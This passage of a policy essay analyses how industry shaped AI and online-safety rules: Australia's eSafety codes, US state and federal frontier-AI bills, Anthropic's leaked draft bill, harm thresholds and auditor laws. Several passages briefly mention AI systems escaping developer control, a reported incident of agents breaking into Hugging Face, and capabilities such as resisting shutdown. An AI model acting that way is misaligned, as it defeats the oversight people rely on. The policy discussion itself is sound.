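The request that most closely matches the text is not in the table. The draft used a service's main function to determine which standard or code applied to it. Industry associations and some companies asked for a test based on the service's main purpose, as in the registered codes, and the Commissioner adopted it. The change made the rules easier to apply and took little away from users, so industry seems simply to have had the better argument.

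The more important exception excuses companies from measures that are not "reasonably practicable". A company can now cite cost or its business model, but neither is enough on its own, and the company must weigh it against the severity of the harm. Some companies had complained that the standards would be expensive. According to the Explanatory Statement, eSafety asked for estimates and received none, so it used figures from a British assessment of a broader law. Companies thus won an exception based partly on costs they had declined to disclose. Messaging services must still report where and why they found detection impracticable.

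### The exception for encrypted services

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the company carrying it cannot check it against a list of fingerprints. The industry's refused code placed no duty on closed and encrypted messaging services to detect known material. The Commissioner's draft imposed this duty except where detection was technically infeasible. The final standard expressly does not require companies to build a way to decrypt messages or weaken their encryption. A company that relies on the exception must take appropriate alternative action.

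Organisations other than the large platforms also asked for this wording. *Joint letter in response to Australian eSafety proposed industry standards* objected that the drafts contained no specific safeguards for encrypted services. The Australian email company Fastmail sided with Signal, Proton, Mozilla and the Tor Project against the scanning proposals, according to iTnews' *eSafety's online storage and message scans "not technically good" solution says Fastmail*. Several of these organisations sell or run private communication services, so they are interested parties. Their users share that interest because a weakness built to find criminals could also help hackers or a hostile government.

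How much the companies gained is debatable. During the consultation, eSafety had already denied in its *Statement on end-to-end encryption and draft industry standards* that the drafts required companies to weaken encryption. If so, the new exception only wrote the regulator's existing intention into the standards. But a later Commissioner could have taken a different view, so the exception gave the companies protection that a press statement could not. After parliamentary scrutiny, eSafety published further statements to clarify that protection.

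The result fell between the two drafts. Companies lost the exemption for storage services and most messaging services, but kept one for cases where scanning would break encryption. *eSafety mandates file scanning technology, but offers flexibility* also reported that the Commissioner had kept the scanning requirement but made some changes in response to privacy and security concerns.

### Duties on AI services

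The standard for designated internet services, which took effect in December 2024, dealt with AI most directly. Its strictest AI duties apply to "high impact" generators, which lack sufficient controls to stop users from creating pornography or material that Australia would refuse to classify. eSafety's *Registration of the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) gives the example of some apps that digitally undress people in photographs. Providers of high impact generators must test their models regularly, prevent them from generating abuse material, and have automatic systems for detecting it in training data, prompts and outputs.

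A service with good enough controls falls outside the category. This gives companies a reason to install controls, but it leaves each company to make the first judgment of whether its controls are good enough. After the consultation, the Commissioner added a duty to notify eSafety of riskier product changes, which partly addresses this problem.

Developers that supply models to other businesses face the lightest requirements. They must keep records, notify eSafety of certain changes and answer its requests for risk assessments. The Commissioner described this lighter treatment as limited to "this stage" and said that child safety experts had supported keeping the duties on consumer services and model platforms. However, a developer chooses the training data and can remove abuse images before training, which is harder for a business that buys access to the finished model.

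### Companion chatbots

The second round began in July 2024, with notices to all of the original six associations except BSA. The new codes were meant to keep children away from pornography, high-impact violence, and material about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. The associations consulted the public in October and November. The drafts were due in December, but eSafety extended the deadline several times at the industry's request, partly because Australia was preparing a minimum age for social media.

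In April 2025 the Commissioner told the associations that none of the drafts qualified. The associations revised the drafts in May, and she registered three in June. According to eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*, one of her main remaining concerns was AI companions, chatbots that users talk to as friends or partners. The drafts covered them on some services but not inside messaging or social media services, so a company could have avoided the rules by moving its chatbot into a messaging app. The associations sent final drafts on 4 July, and she registered the other six codes in September.

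The published sequence links the chatbot change to the Commissioner's letter but links no change to the public consultation, which had ended seven months earlier.

The harm was also harder to define than in the first round. AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids* reported that Inman Grant called the content "lawful but awful". The codes borrowed their categories from a film ratings scheme designed for finished works that a classifier can watch from beginning to end. A chatbot writes its replies as the conversation unfolds, and weeks of encouragement to eat less could harm a child even if no single message would earn a restricted rating.

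The six codes took effect on 9 March 2026. A companion chatbot must either stop generating sexually explicit and other restricted material or use appropriate age checks to keep children away from it. The chatbot must also provide crisis and mental health information. A company that breaches a direction to comply can face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

There is little evidence about the codes' results. In March 2026 eSafety reported on Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online* notes that most relied on users to declare their own age. But eSafety had sent the companies its questions in October 2025, so their answers describe the services before the codes applied. Some of the companies have since improved their age checks. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet*, issued in April 2026, says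 the office will monitor how companies implement the codes.

In one survey, 19% of children aged 10 to 15 had seen sexual images or videos online in the previous year. Repeating the survey could show whether children see less of this material, but it would not measure harmful conversations with chatbots.

### Age-check vendors and the government's trial

The second round of codes created a market for age-check vendors, although a smaller one than a blanket duty to check ages would have. A chatbot company can comply without age checks by blocking restricted material for everyone, but it needs them if it wants to keep offering sexual conversations to adults. Vendors therefore benefit most from services whose business depends on restricted content.

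The Australian government also funded a trial of age-check technology to inform its wider policy on children and the internet. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies such products, ran the trial with vendors that had volunteered their products. The company concluded in 2025 that age checks could be private, efficient and effective, although no single method suited every service.

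This arrangement calls for caution because a certifier earns more when governments require checks, so it gains from a favourable conclusion even if it tests every product honestly. The vendors that volunteer are also likely to have the better products. However, few others have the skill to test these systems, and a certifier that approved poor products would damage its own business. Published error rates for each product and age group would be better evidence than either argument.

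The error rates matter because whether a check is "effective" depends on the pass mark a service sets. Suppose software estimates age from a face, with errors that follow a bell curve and a standard deviation of two years. If the service admits everyone who appears to be 18 or older, about 31% of 17-year-olds get in. Raising the pass mark to 21 cuts this to about 2%, but 69% of 20-year-olds then fail and have to prove their age some other way, for instance with an identity document. A vendor could truthfully call either setting effective. The stricter one protects more children, but more adults have to hand over documents, and vendors sell more checks.

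### The definition and the power to replace a draft

The Commissioner's power to refuse a draft probably mattered more than the clear definition of abuse material. In the first round, the associations used the same definition as the Commissioner but still left out storage services, and she added them. In the second round the harm was less clear, yet the drafts again changed after she objected. The EU's code for general-purpose AI is a rough comparison. Abuse material was just as plainly illegal there, but the final text let each company judge whether such material was a systemic risk.

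The definition helped the eSafety Commissioner use the power. Nobody in the first round could argue that verified abuse images were harmless, and hash matching was already in wide use, so the associations had to base their arguments on privacy and differences between services. She made her largest concessions on encrypted messages and AI model developers, where the precautions were less settled. Companies may have had a stronger case in those areas, or she may have found it harder to prove them wrong.

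Replacing a refused draft with a standard also takes time. The five codes that the Commissioner accepted in May 2023 took effect 20 months after she had asked for them, and the two standards took 32 months. Storage and messaging companies that had offered too little therefore had an extra year without binding duties. The Act could remove that advantage by letting an interim standard apply as soon as the Commissioner refuses a code.

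## Voluntary commitments and catastrophic-harm thresholds in US law

Australia's eSafety Commissioner could write her own rule when the industry's draft was too weak. US officials had no comparable power over AI developers in 2023, so the White House asked the companies for voluntary commitments. State and federal lawmakers later built on those commitments and had to define the harm they wanted to prevent. Most chose nearly the same thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

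### From promises to published frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration to test their models before release, protect them against theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. Officials and the companies agreed on the text without publishing a draft for comment. The commitments contained no measure of harm and no penalties.

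The British and South Korean governments obtained more specific promises from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks stating when a model's risks would become "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Each company would choose its own thresholds, perhaps with advice from its home government. Again, nobody consulted the public on a draft.

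Some developers had already written such frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Companies write these documents themselves and can set very high thresholds for harm. OpenAI's 2025 revision defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

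California made the frameworks compulsory in September 2025 through a law known as SB 53. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Each company still sets the thresholds in its framework and may revise the framework if it publishes its reasons.

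Anthropic would have preferred federal rules but backed the bill because it thought Washington was too slow, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. It probably gave up little by doing so, since it already published a framework and the law would make its competitors do the same. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had described this motive, but it doesn't make the law a bad one.

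The public had more say in SB 53 than in the earlier voluntary commitments. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took comments on it and issued the final version in June. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, then added the duty to publish a framework. By then companies had been writing frameworks for almost two years, and the commenters were discussing whether to require a document whose form the companies had already settled.

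### How the states defined the harm

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Critical harm covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks and from crimes that a model commits with little supervision. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties".

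SB 1047 is one of the few US cases in which outsiders can compare a company's request with the bill's text before and after it. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to punish companies for disasters instead of for inadequate precautions. In August the legislators dropped the agency and barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties until harm had occurred or was imminent. Wiener said the amendments addressed Anthropic's core concerns. Anthropic had not asked legislators to change the bill's casualty threshold.

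Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. One of his reasons was that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of crossing it. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, lowers the casualty threshold to California's figure of 50 people, which on its own would make the law stricter, but it drops the ban on release.

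The table compares these texts with the federal proposals of 2026.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Causes | What the definition triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | CBRN weapons (casualties only); attacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a barely supervised model; comparable harms | Duty of care, no release at unreasonable risk, lawsuits by the state |
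| SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; escape from control | Published framework, incident reports |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | CBRN weapons; crimes by an unsupervised model | Ban on release at unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Close to SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports |
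| Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack; harmful autonomous action | Published framework, audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Non-public help with CBRN or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; escape from control | The same, plus emergency orders if the risk is imminent |
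| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Biological weapon; cyberattack; escape from control | Testing and disclosure; a court order if the risk is imminent |

### What the numbers leave out

In SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the deaths or damage must arise from a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit 40,000 separate frauds costing $50,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. Mother Jones objected that Anthropic's draft would not cover AI-powered fraud at all, or a model likely to kill only a few people.

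The threshold also applies to a risk of harm, and none of these texts sets a minimum probability. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", which could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. Officials therefore have a precise casualty figure but no figure for the hardest judgement, which is how likely the harm must be.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a developer's precautions as adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and it might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the probability of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the precautions are adequate. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and they are not. But a developer that persuaded the assessor to value the benefits at $40 billion would pass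 at 3% too. Nobody has measured the probability, and the company knows the most about the benefits, so an interested party has plenty of room to influence the result, even though the test looks objective.

Incident reporting depends less on the casualty figure. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has no such condition. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so the loss of control alone would probably not have required a report under SB 53, but it would have under the FRONTIER Act.

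### The FRONTIER Act and its changes

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House of Representatives, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to preempt, or override, state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal think tank, he eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, with its advanced hacking abilities, had motivated her.

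On 4 June 2026 the two sponsors released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that they wanted to "solicit feedback from stakeholders, experts, and the public". Section 553 does not apply to Congress, so they had no duty to publish the feedback or respond to it.

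The draft would have frozen state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the freeze would cover a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). BSA, the software association that had commented on the EU's labelling code, and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft. Critics of the freeze included the campaign groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the union federation AFL-CIO (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). More than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress asking it to remove the freeze (Axios, 2026, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*).

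Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into several bills and introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The act replaced the freeze with a narrower clause that would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause was aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, and their protections for minors. Under this wording, the two California laws that Trahan's office named in June would probably survive.

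The July bill also changed which companies it covers. The June draft applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act applies them to developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, which includes well-funded laboratories that sell very little. Stricter duties apply above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold because they let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power.

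Section 8 contains the strongest power in the bill. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend its release, its development, or its use inside the company. The process has these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, normally giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency the Secretary can skip both.
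2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lapses after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Penalties reach $10 million per violation per day. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on these grounds, which would protect developers from improvised orders. LawAI had called it a serious problem that the government could use authorities not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the affected company.

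The bill would also create the formal consultation that the June draft lacked. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, following section 553, so outsiders could comment for the first time on a proposed rule about what the frameworks must contain.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new summary that changed the clause on state laws to "floor preemption", under which the federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raised the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". It isn't obvious, for example, whether a state law that demands faster incident reports from fewer companies is more protective.

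The state legislators had asked for the clause to be removed and got most of what they wanted, but their letter does not explain the timing well. Five months had passed, rogue AI incidents had dominated the summer, and on 3 November Democrats had won majorities in both houses, which reduced their need to compromise with Republicans on state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

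Technology companies still want one national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) attributes about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's own economist assumed. As reported, the estimate includes the possible costs of state laws but not the harm they might prevent.

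The bill had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The full text of the new version was still unpublished at the end of the month. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The company told reporters that the bill represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework it had published in June, but it would not say how widely it had pitched the text, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Anthropic had drafted legislation that would regulate its own business and shown it to lawmakers privately, as lobbyists routinely do in Washington.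 The leak let the public read the draft before Congress acted on it.

The draft would apply only to developers of very large models, who would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and accept regular outside evaluation. The framework behind it set the thresholds at $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

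The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty and damage figures, so most of the dispute was about who could act on them.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft |
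|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to later review | A federal court in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| How does the court treat the government's evidence? | The Secretary must justify the order at a hearing; courts review it afterwards | Without deference to Commerce or the evaluators |
| Can other federal bodies halt it on these grounds? | No | No |
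| Can Commerce write detailed safety standards? | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Can states suspend a model over catastrophic risk? | No specific ban | No |

Critics most strongly opposed the procedure for halting a model. Commerce would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's, and the court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Because the draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model, he thought it probably made a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, agreed, and added that only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

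Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, argued that by Anthropic's own standard, the draft should not have preempted any state laws. In its framework, Anthropic had opposed preemption unless federal law matched the framework's strongest proposals. Bores considered the draft weaker than the framework, and weaker than some state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered.

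Other comments were more favourable. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and said it went further than other leading developers' proposals, though it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdown. He could see a reason to limit those two powers, because they were the easiest for a president who disliked a particular company to abuse. Anthropic had reason to take this risk seriously. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* noted that the Pentagon had banned the company in February and that the government had forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Hashim also credited the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

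The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of these reactions in a post on thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, and drew a harsher conclusion from the same facts. He thought Anthropic feared rules the government might enforce against it more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. The draft fits that reading, but a company that sincerely feared arbitrary power would have asked for much the same text.

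Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the criticism in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also on thezvi. He said the risk threshold came directly from existing California law and did not absolve companies of liability, and that it was probably time to re-evaluate the threshold. He defended court approval as a protection against abuse, comparing it with emergency action on workplace safety, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace risks are ordinary dangers, while mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to halt a model first and argue in court afterwards.

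Cimino's point about California is accurate for the casualty and damage figures, but it omits two differences. Anthropic's draft, as the press reported it, lists fewer causes than California's law, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting without human supervision. California's threshold determines what a company must write about and report. Anthropic's draft also uses the threshold to decide when the government may intervene, so a high figure matters far more. The FRONTIER Act does the same, so this objection applies to both bills.

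Mowshowitz cited the Hugging Face attack to argue that the threshold was too high, since without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage the attack "would not trigger anything". That claim seems right about the power to halt a model but too strong about reporting, because Cimino said the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had made the opposite complaint in October 2025, a year before the leak. He accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to capture its regulators and blamed it for the wave of state AI bills. The draft would override part of the state legislation he complained about. It would also exempt small developers, so it is unlikely to keep start-ups out, although it might burden a large rival that had spent less on safety. Sacks suspected Anthropic of wanting strict rules that hurt others,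 whereas the safety advocates suspected it of wanting weak rules that protected itself.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told lawmakers its draft bill's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and would change. Cimino said the new version would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. He also said the draft did not affect the government's other national security powers, which seems to conflict with the reported ban on any other agency suspending a model. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, and Baker Botts was still describing the original on 5 November.

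### Technical safety and voluntary standards

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that the techniques companies present as protective can also influence the law, even if they work well. Some, such as encryption and synthetic data, may put a company's use of data outside the scope of existing rules. Others, including model evaluations and methods for making models behave as intended, can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls.

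The move from SB 1047 to SB 53 is consistent with the argument, because it replaced a duty to prevent harm with a duty to publish and follow a framework, a type of document that companies had invented. Frameworks under the FRONTIER Act are likewise expected to incorporate widely accepted "industry approaches". But Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 did not concern companies' safety techniques, and the academics he consulted might have recommended transparency anyway. The frameworks made it easier to write a weaker law, but it is unclear whether they made a stronger one less likely.

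Anthropic's announcement of what its Mythos model could do is a counterexample. This technical claim about safety helped persuade Trahan to support binding rules rather than voluntary standards, perhaps because it described a danger and not a solution. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so companies would no longer have the final say over them.

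The strongest support for Yew and Judge comes from the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump would name somebody to oversee it. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It followed a summer of serious incidents and gave the companies an official alternative to point to while Congress was considering a bill with fines.

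Like the 2023 commitments, the accord set no penalty for breaking it, despite three years of experience with safety frameworks. Pressure for legislation continued, though, and Trahan strengthened her bill less than two months later. A future Congress could turn the accord's promises into legal duties, as California did with safety frameworks.

### Influence over a precise definition

A precise definition is easy to copy, and drafters who copy it also adopt the compromises behind it. Mowshowitz describes the thresholds as a trade-off between people worried about AI, who wanted lower figures, and industry, which wanted higher ones. The evidence about AI gives no reason why the threshold should be 50 people instead of 20 or 200. Once California had enacted its figures, later drafters could adopt them without defending them, as Cimino did.

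The figures did limit influence in one way, by making other changes easier to find. The texts were so similar that lawyers and campaigners needed only a day or two to find that Anthropic's draft had changed who decides, what a court must consider and what states may do. A new definition of harm would have made the drafts harder to compare. But the figures did not prevent those changes, since a company can accept the agreed number and ask for a weaker power to go with it. Anthropic had asked for something similar in 2024, when SB 1047 still left "mass casualties" undefined.

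The definition of catastrophic risk can also determine how much power states lose. The July version of the FRONTIER Act barred new state obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, so a state could arguably still have required disclosure about risks below the threshold. A company that wanted few duties would have preferred a narrow definition, but one that wanted few state laws might have preferred a broad one. Trahan's floor removes most of this conflict because stricter state laws would survive under either definition.

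The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines the danger by what a system can do rather than by the number of casualties. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Officials could test for these abilities before anybody was hurt, whereas a threshold of 50 deaths requires them to forecast harm. But AI companies own the models and design many of the tests, so a definition based on capabilities would give them a new subject to lobby on.

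## Rules for the auditors of AI developers

Developers write their own safety frameworks, so an official who reads one learns what the company has promised but not whether it keeps the promise. Some state legislators therefore wanted outsiders to check. Requiring these checks by law creates customers for auditors, and organisations that hoped to do the auditing helped shape the rules.

### What an audit would examine

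Auditing an AI developer can involve two kinds of work. In an audit of controls, the auditor compares the company's conduct with its rules. If a framework requires a senior executive to approve each release after tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons, the auditor finds the test results, checks who signed them and when, and interviews the staff. In a technical evaluation, the evaluator tests the model itself, tries to get past its safeguards, and compares the results with the developer's claims.

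Accountancy firms already audit the security controls of software companies and could extend that work to AI developers. Few organisations can test the most advanced models. METR and Apollo Research, two specialist research organisations, have tested models for leading developers before release, but the developers decided how much access to give them.

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They were opposing a bill on auditors, so they had reason to stress the shortage. But Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, similarly estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify under the bill it was promoting.

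### Rules in Illinois, California and Congress

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers when it enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois Senate began amending the bill on 11 May 2026, and by 29 May the bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Outsiders therefore had less than three weeks to respond to the amendments. The governor signed the bill in July.

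The audit duty covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

California passed two complementary bills in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in the risks of AI. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

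The most detailed published federal audit rules are in the June 2026 discussion draft. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, kept the requirement for outside audits.

| Question | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 | California, AB 1405 | Federal discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers be audited? | Yearly from January 2028 | No | No | Every six months, for large developers |
| Who may audit? | Any independent third party | The state designates experts, but developers may use others | Only registered auditors, from January 2029 | Only licensed organisations |
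| Who approves auditors? | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Conflicts of interest | Auditor discloses them in its report | No operational or management dependence on the client; no pay tied to the result | No interest likely to impair independence; no job-seeking with the client during the audit | Center writes the rules |

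Illinois gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The federal draft adds access to staff and unredacted records. California's SB 813 creates no right of access, so an expert the state has designated would see only what the developer agreed to show.

California must publish its criteria for designating experts by January 2028, the month in which Illinois developers become subject to audits, but its register need not open until a year later. Firms that no state has vetted may therefore carry out the first Illinois audits. MultiState, in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, sees the delay until 2028 as time for the AI safety community to build its auditing expertise, while Skadden sees it as time for developers to prepare.

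The FRONTIER Act could also displace the Illinois audits. The November version would leave more protective state laws in place, but it is unclear whether Illinois's annual audit would count as more protective than a federal audit that covered different subjects.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In March, McNerney replaced the whole text with a plan for AI. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source, or sponsor, which in California means an outside group that promotes a bill.

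The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the plan changed substantially. At first, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody, the developer could have used the certificate as a complete defence in court unless its misconduct was intentional. This would have given developers a strong reason to buy certificates, which only a few bodies could have issued.

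Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee objected in April 2025 that the shield removed the developer's reason to keep looking for dangers after certification. They gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and deploys it anyway, and a vehicle running it kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not hold the company or the developer liable. The staff also warned that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards.

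The Consumer Attorneys of California also opposed the shield. Its members earn money by suing on behalf of injured people, so they have a stake in keeping such lawsuits possible, but the group's argument did not depend on that stake. It pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. Three other groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, asked for the shield to be removed and noted that perhaps only the sponsor could meet the bill's requirements for certifiers.

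McNerney first weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. By January 2026 the presumption was gone too. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but not conclusive. This is one of the closer matches between a request and a change in US AI legislation, although the committee's own staff had made the same argument and may have had more influence than the campaigners.

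BSA, the software trade association, still thought the legal effect was too strong. It argued that if courts gave weight to "identified standards" that the bill left undefined, voluntary audits could become expected in practice.

### From safety standards to internal controls

In June 2026 the bill proposed a commission that would write two sets of standards. Ordinary auditors would check whether an AI system complied with state law. Designated experts would apply an advanced standard, which covered whether a system had reached "a level of risk that is appropriate" for its purpose and the people it affected.

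The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed the draft in July. Encode, an AI safety group, had asked for the legislature to appoint some of the commission's members, and the draft's author agreed to two such appointments. Other amendments, which the committee attributed only to "stakeholder feedback", suited accountants. They redefined the minimum standard in terms of operational effectiveness and internal controls, both familiar in accountancy. They also required the commission to consider standards from professional accountancy bodies and reserved a seat for a practising accountant with experience of auditing technology.

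No accountancy body appears on CalMatters' list of organisations that took a position on the bill. Someone may have made the case privately, or the committee may have borrowed from the profession with the longest experience of auditing.

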